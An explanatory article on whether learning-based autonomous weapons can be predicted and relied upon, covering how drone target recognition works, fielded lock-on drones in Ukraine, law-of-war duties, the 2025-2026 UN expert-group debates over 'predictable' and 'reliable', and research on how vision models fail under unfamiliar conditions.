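# Predictability and reliability of learning-based weapons, compared with human error

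## How a weapon that learns chooses its targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator doing those tasks. Some are decades old and follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs, called learning-based weapons, use machine learning. Their developers train a computer model on thousands of example images or other sensor recordings until it can tell a tank from a truck, and the weapon uses that model to find targets. Armies want these weapons partly because they can still find targets when enemy jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Critics doubt that anyone can predict what such a weapon will do, or show that it makes fewer deadly mistakes than a soldier would.

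### Where the category begins and ends

The definition above follows GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts who discuss "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, under a United Nations weapons convention. The version of 18 December 2025 provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons for which an operator has set the target's parameters beforehand (armoured vehicles, for example) and weapons intended only to destroy equipment. The US Department of Defense's definition leaves out "identify" and covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most commonly cited definition, but add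 that none is universally accepted and that most specialists treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

A person watches the video from a remotely piloted drone and decides what to hit, so even a sophisticated one is not an autonomous weapon. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026.

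Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the category. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe programs that combine satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages to nominate targets for an officer to consider. The same image-recognition model could run in such a program or in a missile, but in the program a person must act on its output before anything is struck. That person may add little if they accept whatever the program recommends, a tendency known as automation bias, but the decision is still formally a human one.

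Weapons that can choose their own targets are hard to classify when the user has already chosen the target. States argued about these cases while revising the definition in September 2026. In the debate of 1 September, recorded in the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate understood the draft to exclude a weapon whose operator has picked one highly individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one identifiable group, such as a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. Enemy fighters scattered over a battlefield would not be such a group. Three days later the chair made a similar distinction, according to another United Nations transcript. He said that a formation is a specific group if the personnel have themselves decided to attack it, but that the weapon is autonomous if the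 system picks objects out of a category. He also recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair's two remarks are hard to reconcile for a drone that can select targets on its own but is being flown by a pilot.

### From a camera image to an attack

Suppose a small drone is looking for tanks. The numbers in this example are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical. The drone's camera delivers 30 images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 920,000 numbers per image. In a step called detection, a neural network (a long chain of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers in it) uses these values to mark out rectangles that probably contain an object.

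For each rectangle the network then produces one raw value for every class on its list. Say the list has three entries, and the values are 4.0 for tank, 2.5 for truck and 0.5 for background. A standard formula turns them into scores that add up to 1:

score of a class = e^(its raw value) ÷ the sum of e^(raw value) over all classes

Here the scores are 0.80 for tank, 0.18 for truck and 0.02 for background. A score of 0.80 does not by itself mean that 80 in 100 such objects are tanks, although the scores look like probabilities and engineers often call them the network's confidence. Somebody would have to check that against ground truth, the independently established identity of each object. The list of categories has no entry for a farm tractor, so the network has to score one as tank, truck or background.

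The drone then compares its score with a threshold that people set in advance. If the threshold is 0.75, the drone treats this rectangle as a tank; if it is 0.85, the drone flies on. A higher threshold generally means fewer mistaken attacks (attacks on people or objects that are not lawful targets) but more missed targets. Because any single image can be a fluke, a sensible designer would require the score to reach the threshold in several images, perhaps eight out of ten consecutive ones.

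The software must also track objects, which means working out that the tank in this image is the same one as in the image from a thirtieth of a second ago. It estimates where the tank should have moved, looks for a matching rectangle near that spot and treats it as the same object. If several objects pass the threshold, another rule has to select one, such as the highest score, the nearest object or the first on a priority list. The drone then steers so that the rectangle stays in the middle of the picture and grows, until the drone reaches the target and the charge goes off. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the process more loosely, saying that the computer compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

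People can take part at almost any point in this sequence. A pilot may recognise and select the target and leave only the tracking and steering to the weapon. At the other extreme, people set limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks before activation, and do nothing afterwards.

### What training does, and when it stops

Nobody writes down for the network what a tank looks like. The network starts out with arbitrary parameters, the adjustable numbers just mentioned, of which there may be millions, and so its first scores are useless. The training program runs a labelled image through it and computes a penalty, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the score that the correct class received. For the rectangle above, the penalty is 0.22 if the object really was a tank and 1.7 if it was a truck. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction in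 which a small change would lower the penalty, and the program takes a small step that way:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the penalty

The program repeats this over a great many images, until the scores are right for most of the training examples and, the developers hope, for new images too. The result is a file of numbers that reflect anything in the training images that helped lower the penalty. The shape of a turret will have helped, but churned mud or the angle from which drones usually film may have helped too.

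The warship's gun, by contrast, might have a rule to fire at any object that approaches faster than 200 metres per second, is on course to pass within 300 metres of the ship, and sends no friendly identification signal. (These numbers are also invented.) The gun can make terrible mistakes, for instance when a friendly aircraft has a broken transmitter. But an engineer can read the rule and work out what the gun should do for any speed, course and signal. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws a similar contrast in the Financial Times article *Ukraine’s ‘drone war’ hastens development of autonomous weapons*. She says missiles have long followed preprogrammed paths and an algorithm that a person created, whereas a drone with a trained model can find its way and analyse what is in front of it without such a path.

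Most of the difficulty with learning-based weapons depends on when the learning stops. In the simplest case, the developers finish training, fix the model's parameters and copy them onto every drone. This frozen model gives the same image the same scores throughout the war, so testers can at least be sure that the deployed drones use the model they tested.

If developers retrain the model on footage that comes back from the front each week, and crews load the new parameters before the next mission, the weapon is adaptive because its model keeps changing after fielding, even though the model is frozen during each flight. A test report from March may describe a model that no drone carries by May. A more radical kind of adaptive weapon would keep learning in flight, changing its own parameters in response to what it encountered, so no tester could have examined the exact model behind its next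 choice.

The GGE on LAWS addresses this last kind somewhat indirectly. It wants states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Mission parameters are presumably things like the area and type of target, rather than the parameters inside the network. A weapon that kept the instruction "attack tanks" but changed in flight what it classified as a tank would arguably comply with the wording but defeat its purpose.

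### What is in use in late 2026

The fullest public evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns drones that finish an attack a person has begun. These are typically FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) quotes the drone manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk as saying that Ukraine will build more than 7 million of them this year. Pilots often lose the link shortly before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports a Business Insider interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained the remedy. The pilot finds and marks the target, and "target lock" keeps the drone on course if the video or command link drops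 out. Jamming is the main reason links fail, but one drone, the Hornet, can also lose its satellite connection by diving steeply.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a test, watched by its reporters, of such a system, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 from Azhnyuk's firm The Fourth Law. An employee drove a car along a dirt road outside Kyiv. The pilot selected the car, a red flash confirmed the lock, and he let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to the car. Its software can take over for the last 500 metres, and its network draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, according to NPR.

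The example of one car on a dirt road shows that the mechanism works, but not how often the drone hits the right target in smoke, under fire or among civilian cars. Azhnyuk says that artificial intelligence can make its user "10,000 times more effective", but he gives no measurement to support this. Nick Reynolds of the British think-tank RUSI warned in the Financial Times in 2025 that defence manufacturers promise a lot and that the reality in battle is often very different. The only figures on scale that look firm are in the same article, which reports that Ukraine acquired almost 2 million drones in 2024, of which 10,000, about half of one per cent, were AI-enabled. The share has probably grown since then.

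Some lock-on drones are not learning systems. According to UNIAN, terminal guidance ranges from a preprogrammed process to more advanced software with AI. A drone whose pilot picks the target is also not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, although it shares most of its parts with one. But such a drone can still pursue a target that no person chose. For example, if it loses its target behind smoke, the software may lock onto a different vehicle that looks similar.

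Sources disagree about whether any fielded drones go further and choose targets on purpose. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. Ukraine has also said that in its "Spiderweb" raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. That would come close to the definition, but it is one belligerent's account of its own success. Zhluktenko, however, says that the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly the drones manually and neural networks steer only the last stretch. In October 2025 Kyiv Independent's *AI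 drones in Ukraine* judged full autonomy well out of reach, largely because a small drone cannot carry enough computing power, though the field changes quickly and that judgment may be out of date. The more cautious accounts are more detailed and come from people closer to the work, which is a reason to prefer them. They don't rule out exceptions, and outsiders can seldom establish how much control a person had over any one attack.

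Policy may change faster than the hardware. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose the targets, and that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits. One official argued that adversaries will not care about having a human in the loop. Azhnyuk, in Kyiv, similarly argues that a defender who refuses to use such machines loses, because they decide in microseconds while human control can take minutes or hours.

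### The legal duties

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already applies to all these weapons. It binds states, parties to a conflict and individual people, and the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) states explicitly that the law does not bind machines. So the legal question is always whether the people who plan and launch an attack can meet their duties with the weapon they have.

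Under the duty of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects as such. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. They must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing means that spare civilians where they can, and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not what they thought. They may not attack a person who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), which covers anyone who has clearly surrendered or is too badly wounded to resist, as long as that person attempts no hostile act.

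A score of 0.80 for "tank" is relevant to only part of the decision to attack. It doesn't account for a school bus behind the tank. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle may also look much the same on camera as one who is still holding his. Someone has to deal with these problems, either by using judgement at the moment of attack or by setting operating limits tight enough that they are unlikely to arise.

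The last duty, to review the weapon, applies before any fighting. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to review whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Not every state is bound in the same way. Turkey, for example, is not a party to the protocol and told other delegations in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It is also harder to say when a weapon that learns counts as "new". The GGE on LAWS asks for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and weekly retraining could well have that effect.

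## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

The legal duties all require foresight. Commanders may not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, so they need some reasonable expectation of what the weapon will do. Predictability is how well the people responsible for a weapon can foresee its actions and their effects in given circumstances. It depends on what those people know as well as on how the weapon works. A lieutenant who received a drone yesterday may be unable to predict what it will do, even if the engineers who tested it for a year can.

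### Performance, actions and effects

Most people want an artificial intelligence to do what they expect, and for reasons they can understand. Holland Michel (2020) starts from this wish in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, and asks how predictable a weapon needs to be in any given use. The answer depends partly on what someone is trying to predict.

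An engineer who calls a weapon predictable usually means that its technical performance is consistent. If the model recognised 95 out of 100 tanks in trials, it should recognise about 95 out of 100 in the field. A soldier using the weapon is more likely to care about its individual actions, such as whether it will attack a particular vehicle. The commander and the legal adviser have to consider the effects of an attack, such as what it will destroy and who it will kill, including people in nearby houses.

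A weapon can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy one of twelve tanks crossing an empty desert. Nobody can predict which tank it will pick, but the effect is foreseeable, because any choice destroys one enemy tank and kills no civilians. Now suppose a pilot marks a particular military fuel truck in a town and the drone is certain to hit it. The drone's action is fully predictable, but the pilot can't foresee the effects without knowing whether the truck is full and who is sheltering behind it.

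The ethicist Wendell Wallach covered both actions and effects in the definition he gave the members of the UN weapons convention. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he called a weapon predictable if, within the limits of the task it was designed for, it behaves as people anticipated and produces the result they intended. He added that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to some degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. In his view, people only began to need a definition when computers started to learn, because the older engineering standards of reliability were no longer enough.

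### Knowing how many attacks will go wrong, but not which

A known error rate lets an army predict roughly how many of a thousand attacks will be mistaken, but not which ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that good tests show that 3% of a drone's attacks are mistaken. Over 1,000 attacks, the army should expect about 30 mistaken ones and, if the errors are independent of each other, it can be about 95% sure that the number will lie between 20 and 40. But before each launch, including those that go wrong, the crew can only say that the attack has a 97% chance of hitting a lawful target.

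Artillery crews have always relied on statistical prediction. They can't say where a particular shell will land, but they may know that half of their shells land within 50 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 200. The law has never required them to know more about each shell, so statistical prediction can't be inadequate in principle. But a stray shell usually lands fairly near the aim point, so the crew can see on a map which houses are in danger. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank hits the tractor squarely, and it may do so anywhere in its search area, perhaps kilometres from the nearest tank. Its operators might know its error rate as precisely as gunners know theirs and still not know who is in danger.

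Errors are much easier to avoid when a commander knows what they have in common. Suppose 5% of a drone's attacks take place in fog, 60% of those are mistaken, and the drone makes no mistakes in clear air. The overall error rate is 3%, but a commander who knows the pattern can ground the drones in fog and avoid almost all of the mistaken attacks. If the errors have no pattern, the commander has to accept them, have a person check every target, or give up the weapon.

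Even the overall share may be hard to predict, because many drones carry copies of one model and can all make the same error at once, which engineers call correlated failure. If there are 50 attacks a day for 20 days, and each day has a 3% chance of conditions that make every attack go wrong, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 30, as before. But there is a 54% chance of none and a 46% chance of 50 or more, so a commander who plans for about 30 will be wrong.

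### A missile, a dog and a mine

Reliability is narrower than predictability, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It is the probability that a weapon does what its specification requires, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Understandability is a third property, which is how well people can explain why a weapon does what it does.

Air forces use anti-radiation missiles, which fly towards the source of a radar signal, to destroy air-defence radars. Suppose engineers program such a missile to hit the strongest transmitter in a certain frequency band, and a civilian airport has a radar in the same band. If the airport's signal is the strongest, the missile will hit the airport. Any engineer on the project could have predicted this and explained why. The missile is also reliable by its specification, even though the strike is a mistaken attack.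 The same strike would count as a failure if the specification had been "hit enemy radars", so a reliability figure depends on how the task is worded.

A weapon can be predictable and still be bad at telling soldiers from civilians. Predictability does give people a chance to prevent the mistake, but they need to know about the weapon's surroundings as well as the weapon itself. A commander who understands the missile's rule will see the reason not to launch only if they also know where the airport is.

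Assault dogs, by contrast, are opaque. A handler trains the dog to chase and bite whomever he points out, but nobody can inspect its brain to find out why it will bite one man and ignore another. Yet after three years with the dog, its record in similar situations may give the handler excellent grounds for saying that it will attack the right man and let go on command. Opacity by itself therefore does not make prediction impossible, and a neural network with millions of parameters could in principle be trusted on the same grounds.

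The dog shows that an opaque weapon can be dependable, but this is little reason to believe that any given network is. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know how they go wrong. A dog may bite someone who runs, for example, or panic at gunfire. Nobody has comparable experience with a particular network, and its errors may look senseless to people. A dog's handler is also nearby, has only one animal to watch, and can usually pull it off before it kills anyone, whereas an army might load one model onto 10,000 drones.

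Understanding how a weapon works also lets people predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. The warship's hand-written rule, for instance, covers even speeds that never came up in trials. Testers may have found that a neural network recognises tanks in snow, but if they don't know which features it relies on, they have weak grounds for predicting how it will treat tanks under a new kind of camouflage net. Opacity therefore hinders prediction most in new conditions, which wars constantly produce.

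Understanding how a weapon works also doesn't guarantee that its effects can be predicted. An anti-personnel mine consists of little more than a pressure plate, a detonator and some explosive, and it may work nearly every time. But the soldier who buries it can't know whether another soldier or a farmer will step on it, or in which year. The same problem affects any weapon that waits or searches for a long time, whether or not it contains a trained model.

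### The argument from indiscriminate attack

Opponents of learning-based weapons can turn unpredictability into a legal argument:

1. People who launch an attack must direct it at a lawful target and keep its effects within the limits set by the law of war.
2. They can do this only if they can foresee what the weapon will hit, and with what effects.
3. Some learning-based weapons do not allow that foresight.
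4. So it is unlawful to use those weapons.

Hardly anyone disputes that attackers must direct and limit their attacks. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon that they cannot direct at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. It is less clear what counts as one attack when a drone searches a valley for six hours and strikes four times. If the whole flight is a single attack, the person who launched it aimed only at something like "tanks in the valley", which is much less specific than a gunner's target.

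Pakistan's delegate made a good case in Geneva in September 2026 that these duties require foresight. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript, the delegate pointed out that the draft then under discussion asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with the law. They can't do that if they can't anticipate how the weapon will behave. The United States' delegate said that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon.

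Both statements can be true. A soldier has no legal duty to know how a guidance chip works, but needs to know enough about the weapon to estimate civilian harm and choose feasible precautions. The American delegate largely conceded this by proposing that states make a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects understandable so that people can comply with the rules on attack. Other duties therefore require foresight, but it is not a separate duty.

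The law is based on the harm that attackers expect and the precautions that are feasible, so it doesn't require certainty. Türkiye's delegate argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, even one with a human operator. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't answer opponents of these weapons who ask only that attackers "adequately foresee" the effects. Attackers can meet that standard without foreseeing every choice the weapon makes. In the desert example, they can't foresee which tank the drone will choose, but this doesn't matter legally because every vehicle within reach is a lawful target. It would matter very much on a road that refugees share with an army.

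Wallach argued early on that people cannot adequately foresee what some learning-based weapons will do. He regards autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably and have tipping points at which they reorganise themselves. They can fail because of human error, design flaws or rare events that nobody anticipated, and sometimes accidents happen even though nobody did anything wrong. In his view, only exhaustive testing could show whether such a system will misbehave, and armies can't afford it, especially as each corrected error or added feature may change the system's behaviour and require another round. If a system learns constantly, he says, retesting it is impossible. He thinks learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall behaviour less predictable.

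Wallach's argument about constant learning is the most convincing, since testers can never examine the model that attacks, but it doesn't apply to a model that stops learning before it is used. His demand for exhaustive testing also seems too strict, since nobody tests a rifle, a pilot or a dog exhaustively. If predictability is a matter of degree, as he says, people need to know enough about how a weapon will behave for the circumstances they use it in, and whether they do will vary by weapon and place. A drone that keeps changing how it identifies tanks while flying over a crowded town very probably fails this test. It is much less certain how many of the weapons that armies want would fail it.

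### From unlawful uses to banned weapons

Even if every premise is true, the argument only rules out certain uses of a weapon and doesn't settle whether anyone may own it. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems prohibits, in all circumstances, the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. A separate provision prohibits using weapons whose effects the attackers cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Unpredictability usually falls under this second provision. Using a drone whose choices nobody can foresee would be unlawful in a market town, but it might be lawful far out at sea if the only ships within its range are enemy warships.

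An argument for banning a whole class of weapons therefore needs another premise. One possibility is that no realistic battlefield allows the necessary foresight, but showing this would take evidence about each kind of weapon. Wallach adds that the stakes matter, defining risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. With invented numbers, a robot with a machine gun that has a 1 in 100 chance per use of wrongly killing five people causes an average of 0.05 deaths per use. A submarine with a one in a million chance per use of wrongly launching a nuclear missile that kills a million people causes an average of one death per use. That is 20 times as many, although the submarine is 10,000 times less likely to go wrong.

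Wallach concludes that states must prohibit autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads, that deploying systems able to alter their own programming is foolhardy, and that a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions is warranted. His formula supports the nuclear ban well. It gives weaker support to the broad prohibition, because the calculated risk is small for a small warhead in a place with few civilians, but he also bases that prohibition on legal and ethical objections.

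States can also ban weapons by treaty without showing that every use would be unlawful. Türkiye's delegate objected to a draft paragraph against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that states could not use lawfully. The delegate observed that the law of war generally governs how people use weapons, and that bans on making or stockpiling them come from special treaties, such as those on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the mine ban also supports the other side, because many states adopted it in response to what mines did in practice, even though a minefield in an uninhabited mountain pass could be lawful. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations thought its "shall" sounded like a treaty, while a softer verb might weaken existing obligations.

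### Four words in Geneva

The December 2025 version of the expert group's text asked states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, but it did not use the word "predictable". By September 2026, the chair's draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair had removed the qualifier "adequate" because he found it ambiguous, and had made clear that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable.

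On 2 September Pakistan's delegate defended the four terms by explaining what each was for. Predictability lets people anticipate what a system will do, and reliability means that the system does it consistently. Traceability and explainability let investigators find out afterwards what happened. Nobody can hold individuals to account without that information. The chair agreed that such terms were included because individual responsibility is difficult to establish.

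Russia's delegate objected that it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant, or how anyone would apply them. Russia was willing to help define the terms but could not agree merely to mention them. The objection has some merit. Pakistan used "reliability" for what many engineers would call predictable performance. In the afternoon session, the United Kingdom's delegate noted that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, rather than to finding the person responsible. The delegate added that the terms have no distinct legal meaning, although they are common in technical work and in statements by governments. But delegates could define vague terms, and Russia itself appealed to the reliability of these systems in its proposal on testing without defining it.

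The United States had serious concerns about the whole subparagraph. Its proposed replacement kept reliability as something for testers to assess but reduced predictability to "anticipated effects". US policy is stricter than the US interpretation of the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a Pentagon directive requires tests to ensure that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against enemies who adapt, and training that lets operators and commanders understand a system's limitations. A government can, without contradiction, impose these requirements on its own forces and deny that the law demands them. It can also change its policy at any time, which is one reason other states want a legal rule.

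As a compromise, Türkiye, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". This would answer the complaint that the text demanded the impossible, but someone would still have to decide how much predictability is enough. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep the terms. Ukraine wanted to keep predictability and reliability, and its delegate called the requirement common sense because any responsible user of such a weapon wants it to have both. Ukraine's support carries some weight because it has more reason than most to avoid rules that would hamper its drones.

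The chair's revision of 3 September kept most of this language and added explanations of it. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate still praised the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability that afternoon, while Chile's regretted that explainability no longer had the same status. The revision also changed the wording so that states had to ensure that people *can* understand a weapon, because, the chair said, it is difficult to ensure that they do. A state whose commanders never learned their weapon's limits might therefore meet the new wording, though it would have failed to meet the old.

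The group then stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September, which is the official date of adoption, and finished early the next morning. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had broad support. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts are consistent with its description. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important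 paragraphs had been deleted. The chair, presenting the report at the same meeting, said that its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

That is his spoken paraphrase and may differ from the report's exact wording. If it is accurate, the text keeps the idea of foreseeable effects but no longer explicitly demands consistent performance and explicable decisions. This has no direct legal effect because Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and the existing law of war applies regardless. But the next round of talks will start from a text without the four words, and states that want them back will have to persuade the same opponents.

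### The November mandate and the Red Cross's proposal

In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons. Anews reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference's president said the talks will clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

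The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the ICRC's reason is that people who have difficulty predicting and limiting a weapon's effects will also have difficulty complying with the law, particularly the rules that protect civilians. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate such a treaty at once.

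The ICRC's proposal refers to unpredictable weapons, whereas the experts' draft of December 2025 referred to effects that attackers cannot anticipate in the circumstances. To turn the ICRC's phrase into a rule, negotiators would have to specify who must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, how well, and in what surroundings. Almost any definition of "unpredictable" would cover a weapon that changes its own target recognition while it flies over towns, and few would cover a frozen model that looks for warships in an empty stretch of sea for half an hour. A frozen model that looks for military trucks near an inhabited village is a much harder case. Whether the rule should cover it would depend on how well its makers can show what it does when it encounters a vehicle unlike any in its training images.

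## Why learned behaviour is hard to predict

A frozen model gives the same image the same scores every time, but a drone over a village will almost never capture an image its testers have already tried. People can predict what the drone will do only if the model responds to new images much as it did to the test images. Often it doesn't, and engineers know a good deal about why.

### Unfamiliar conditions

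Training puts no direct constraint on a network's scores for images that look different from the training images. Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used for training and testing and the data the network receives in use. Snow, a new make of truck or a tank that has lost its turret can all cause it. Temperature is a less obvious cause. Infrared cameras record heat, so a truck that has just arrived looks different from the same truck after a night in the cold.

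Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at the Dutch research organisation TNO in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained a detector on infrared images of vehicles from three collections, which drones had filmed mostly from 80 to 120 metres up. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter rectangles around the vehicles. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same three collections and 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint. It scored 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, although the vehicles look larger there and a person would probably find them easier to recognise. When the team added real infrared training images from the fourth and fifth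 collections, the scores on them rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Most of the loss therefore came from gaps in the training data, and a smaller part from harder pictures.

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide how badly it handles data from a new source. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on one collection of radar images of ships and tested them on another. One classifier was right 64.5% of the time, but only because it labelled almost every ship a cargo ship, and cargo ships made up 64.5% of the second collection. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats.

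In unfamiliar conditions, a model may raise more false alarms as well as miss more targets. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports on an infrared detector that found between 70% and 93% of small targets in three image collections. In a fourth, which showed tiny ships from space, it found 30%, and its false-alarm rate was about 300 times the highest rate in the other three. A weapon that acted on such detections could miss far more targets and make far more mistaken attacks.

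Conditions can vary enough within one war to change how accurate a model is. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried a general image-recognition model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three online videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, depending on the quality of the footage. Someone who had tested it only on the first two videos would have expected about 85% on the third. The team also points out that testers can't test every possible image, because the number is practically unlimited.

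Making a network larger does not reliably help it cope with changing conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares networks that look for landmines on the surface. Their ranking changed when conditions did, and the larger versions were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

If the training pictures of one kind of tank all come from the same field, the network may learn to rely on the field as much as the tank to classify them.

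Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether a network could identify military vehicles in radar images from the surrounding ground alone. The images came from MSTAR, an American collection of ten vehicle types that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Modern networks identify about 99% of its vehicles correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground, and then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the ground contains information that helps identify the vehicle, but by itself it doesn't show that a network given the whole image relies on that information.

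Tests in new scenes give better evidence that a network can rely on an object's surroundings. Shaya trained a network on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, using images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid most of the surroundings in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the surroundings had been causing some of the errors.

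Still, a gain of 8 points is small beside a loss of 74, so most of the loss must have other causes. The true effect of the ground may be somewhat larger, because Shaya left much of it visible. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was 45, so more than two-thirds of the square was still ground.

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but its basic finding isn't new. Radar researchers warned about the ground in MSTAR as early as 2004, and *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) reports that recognition models tend to learn the background and do much worse on unseen backgrounds. The usual test score doesn't reveal the problem. Shaya compared a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images with one first trained on photographs. They scored almost identically on complete images, but when the vehicle was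 removed, the radar network scored 4 to 6 points higher than the photograph network, so it had learned more from the ground.

If a weapon partly recognises tanks by churned mud, it will give a tractor in churned mud too high a tank score. Trials on the range where the developers filmed their training images won't expose this, because churned mud is a good sign of a tank there.

### High scores for unknown objects

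The imaginary drone described earlier had to classify a tractor as a tank, a truck or background. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), traditional classification methods assign every input to one of the classes from training, even if it belongs to none of them.

The formula for the scores also uses only the differences between the raw values. If a tractor produces raw values of 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for background, its tank score is 0.94, well above a threshold of 0.85. Subtracting 10 from each value gives −5, −8 and −9 but leaves the tank score unchanged. A high score therefore means that "tank" fits much better than anything else on the list, but it may still fit poorly.

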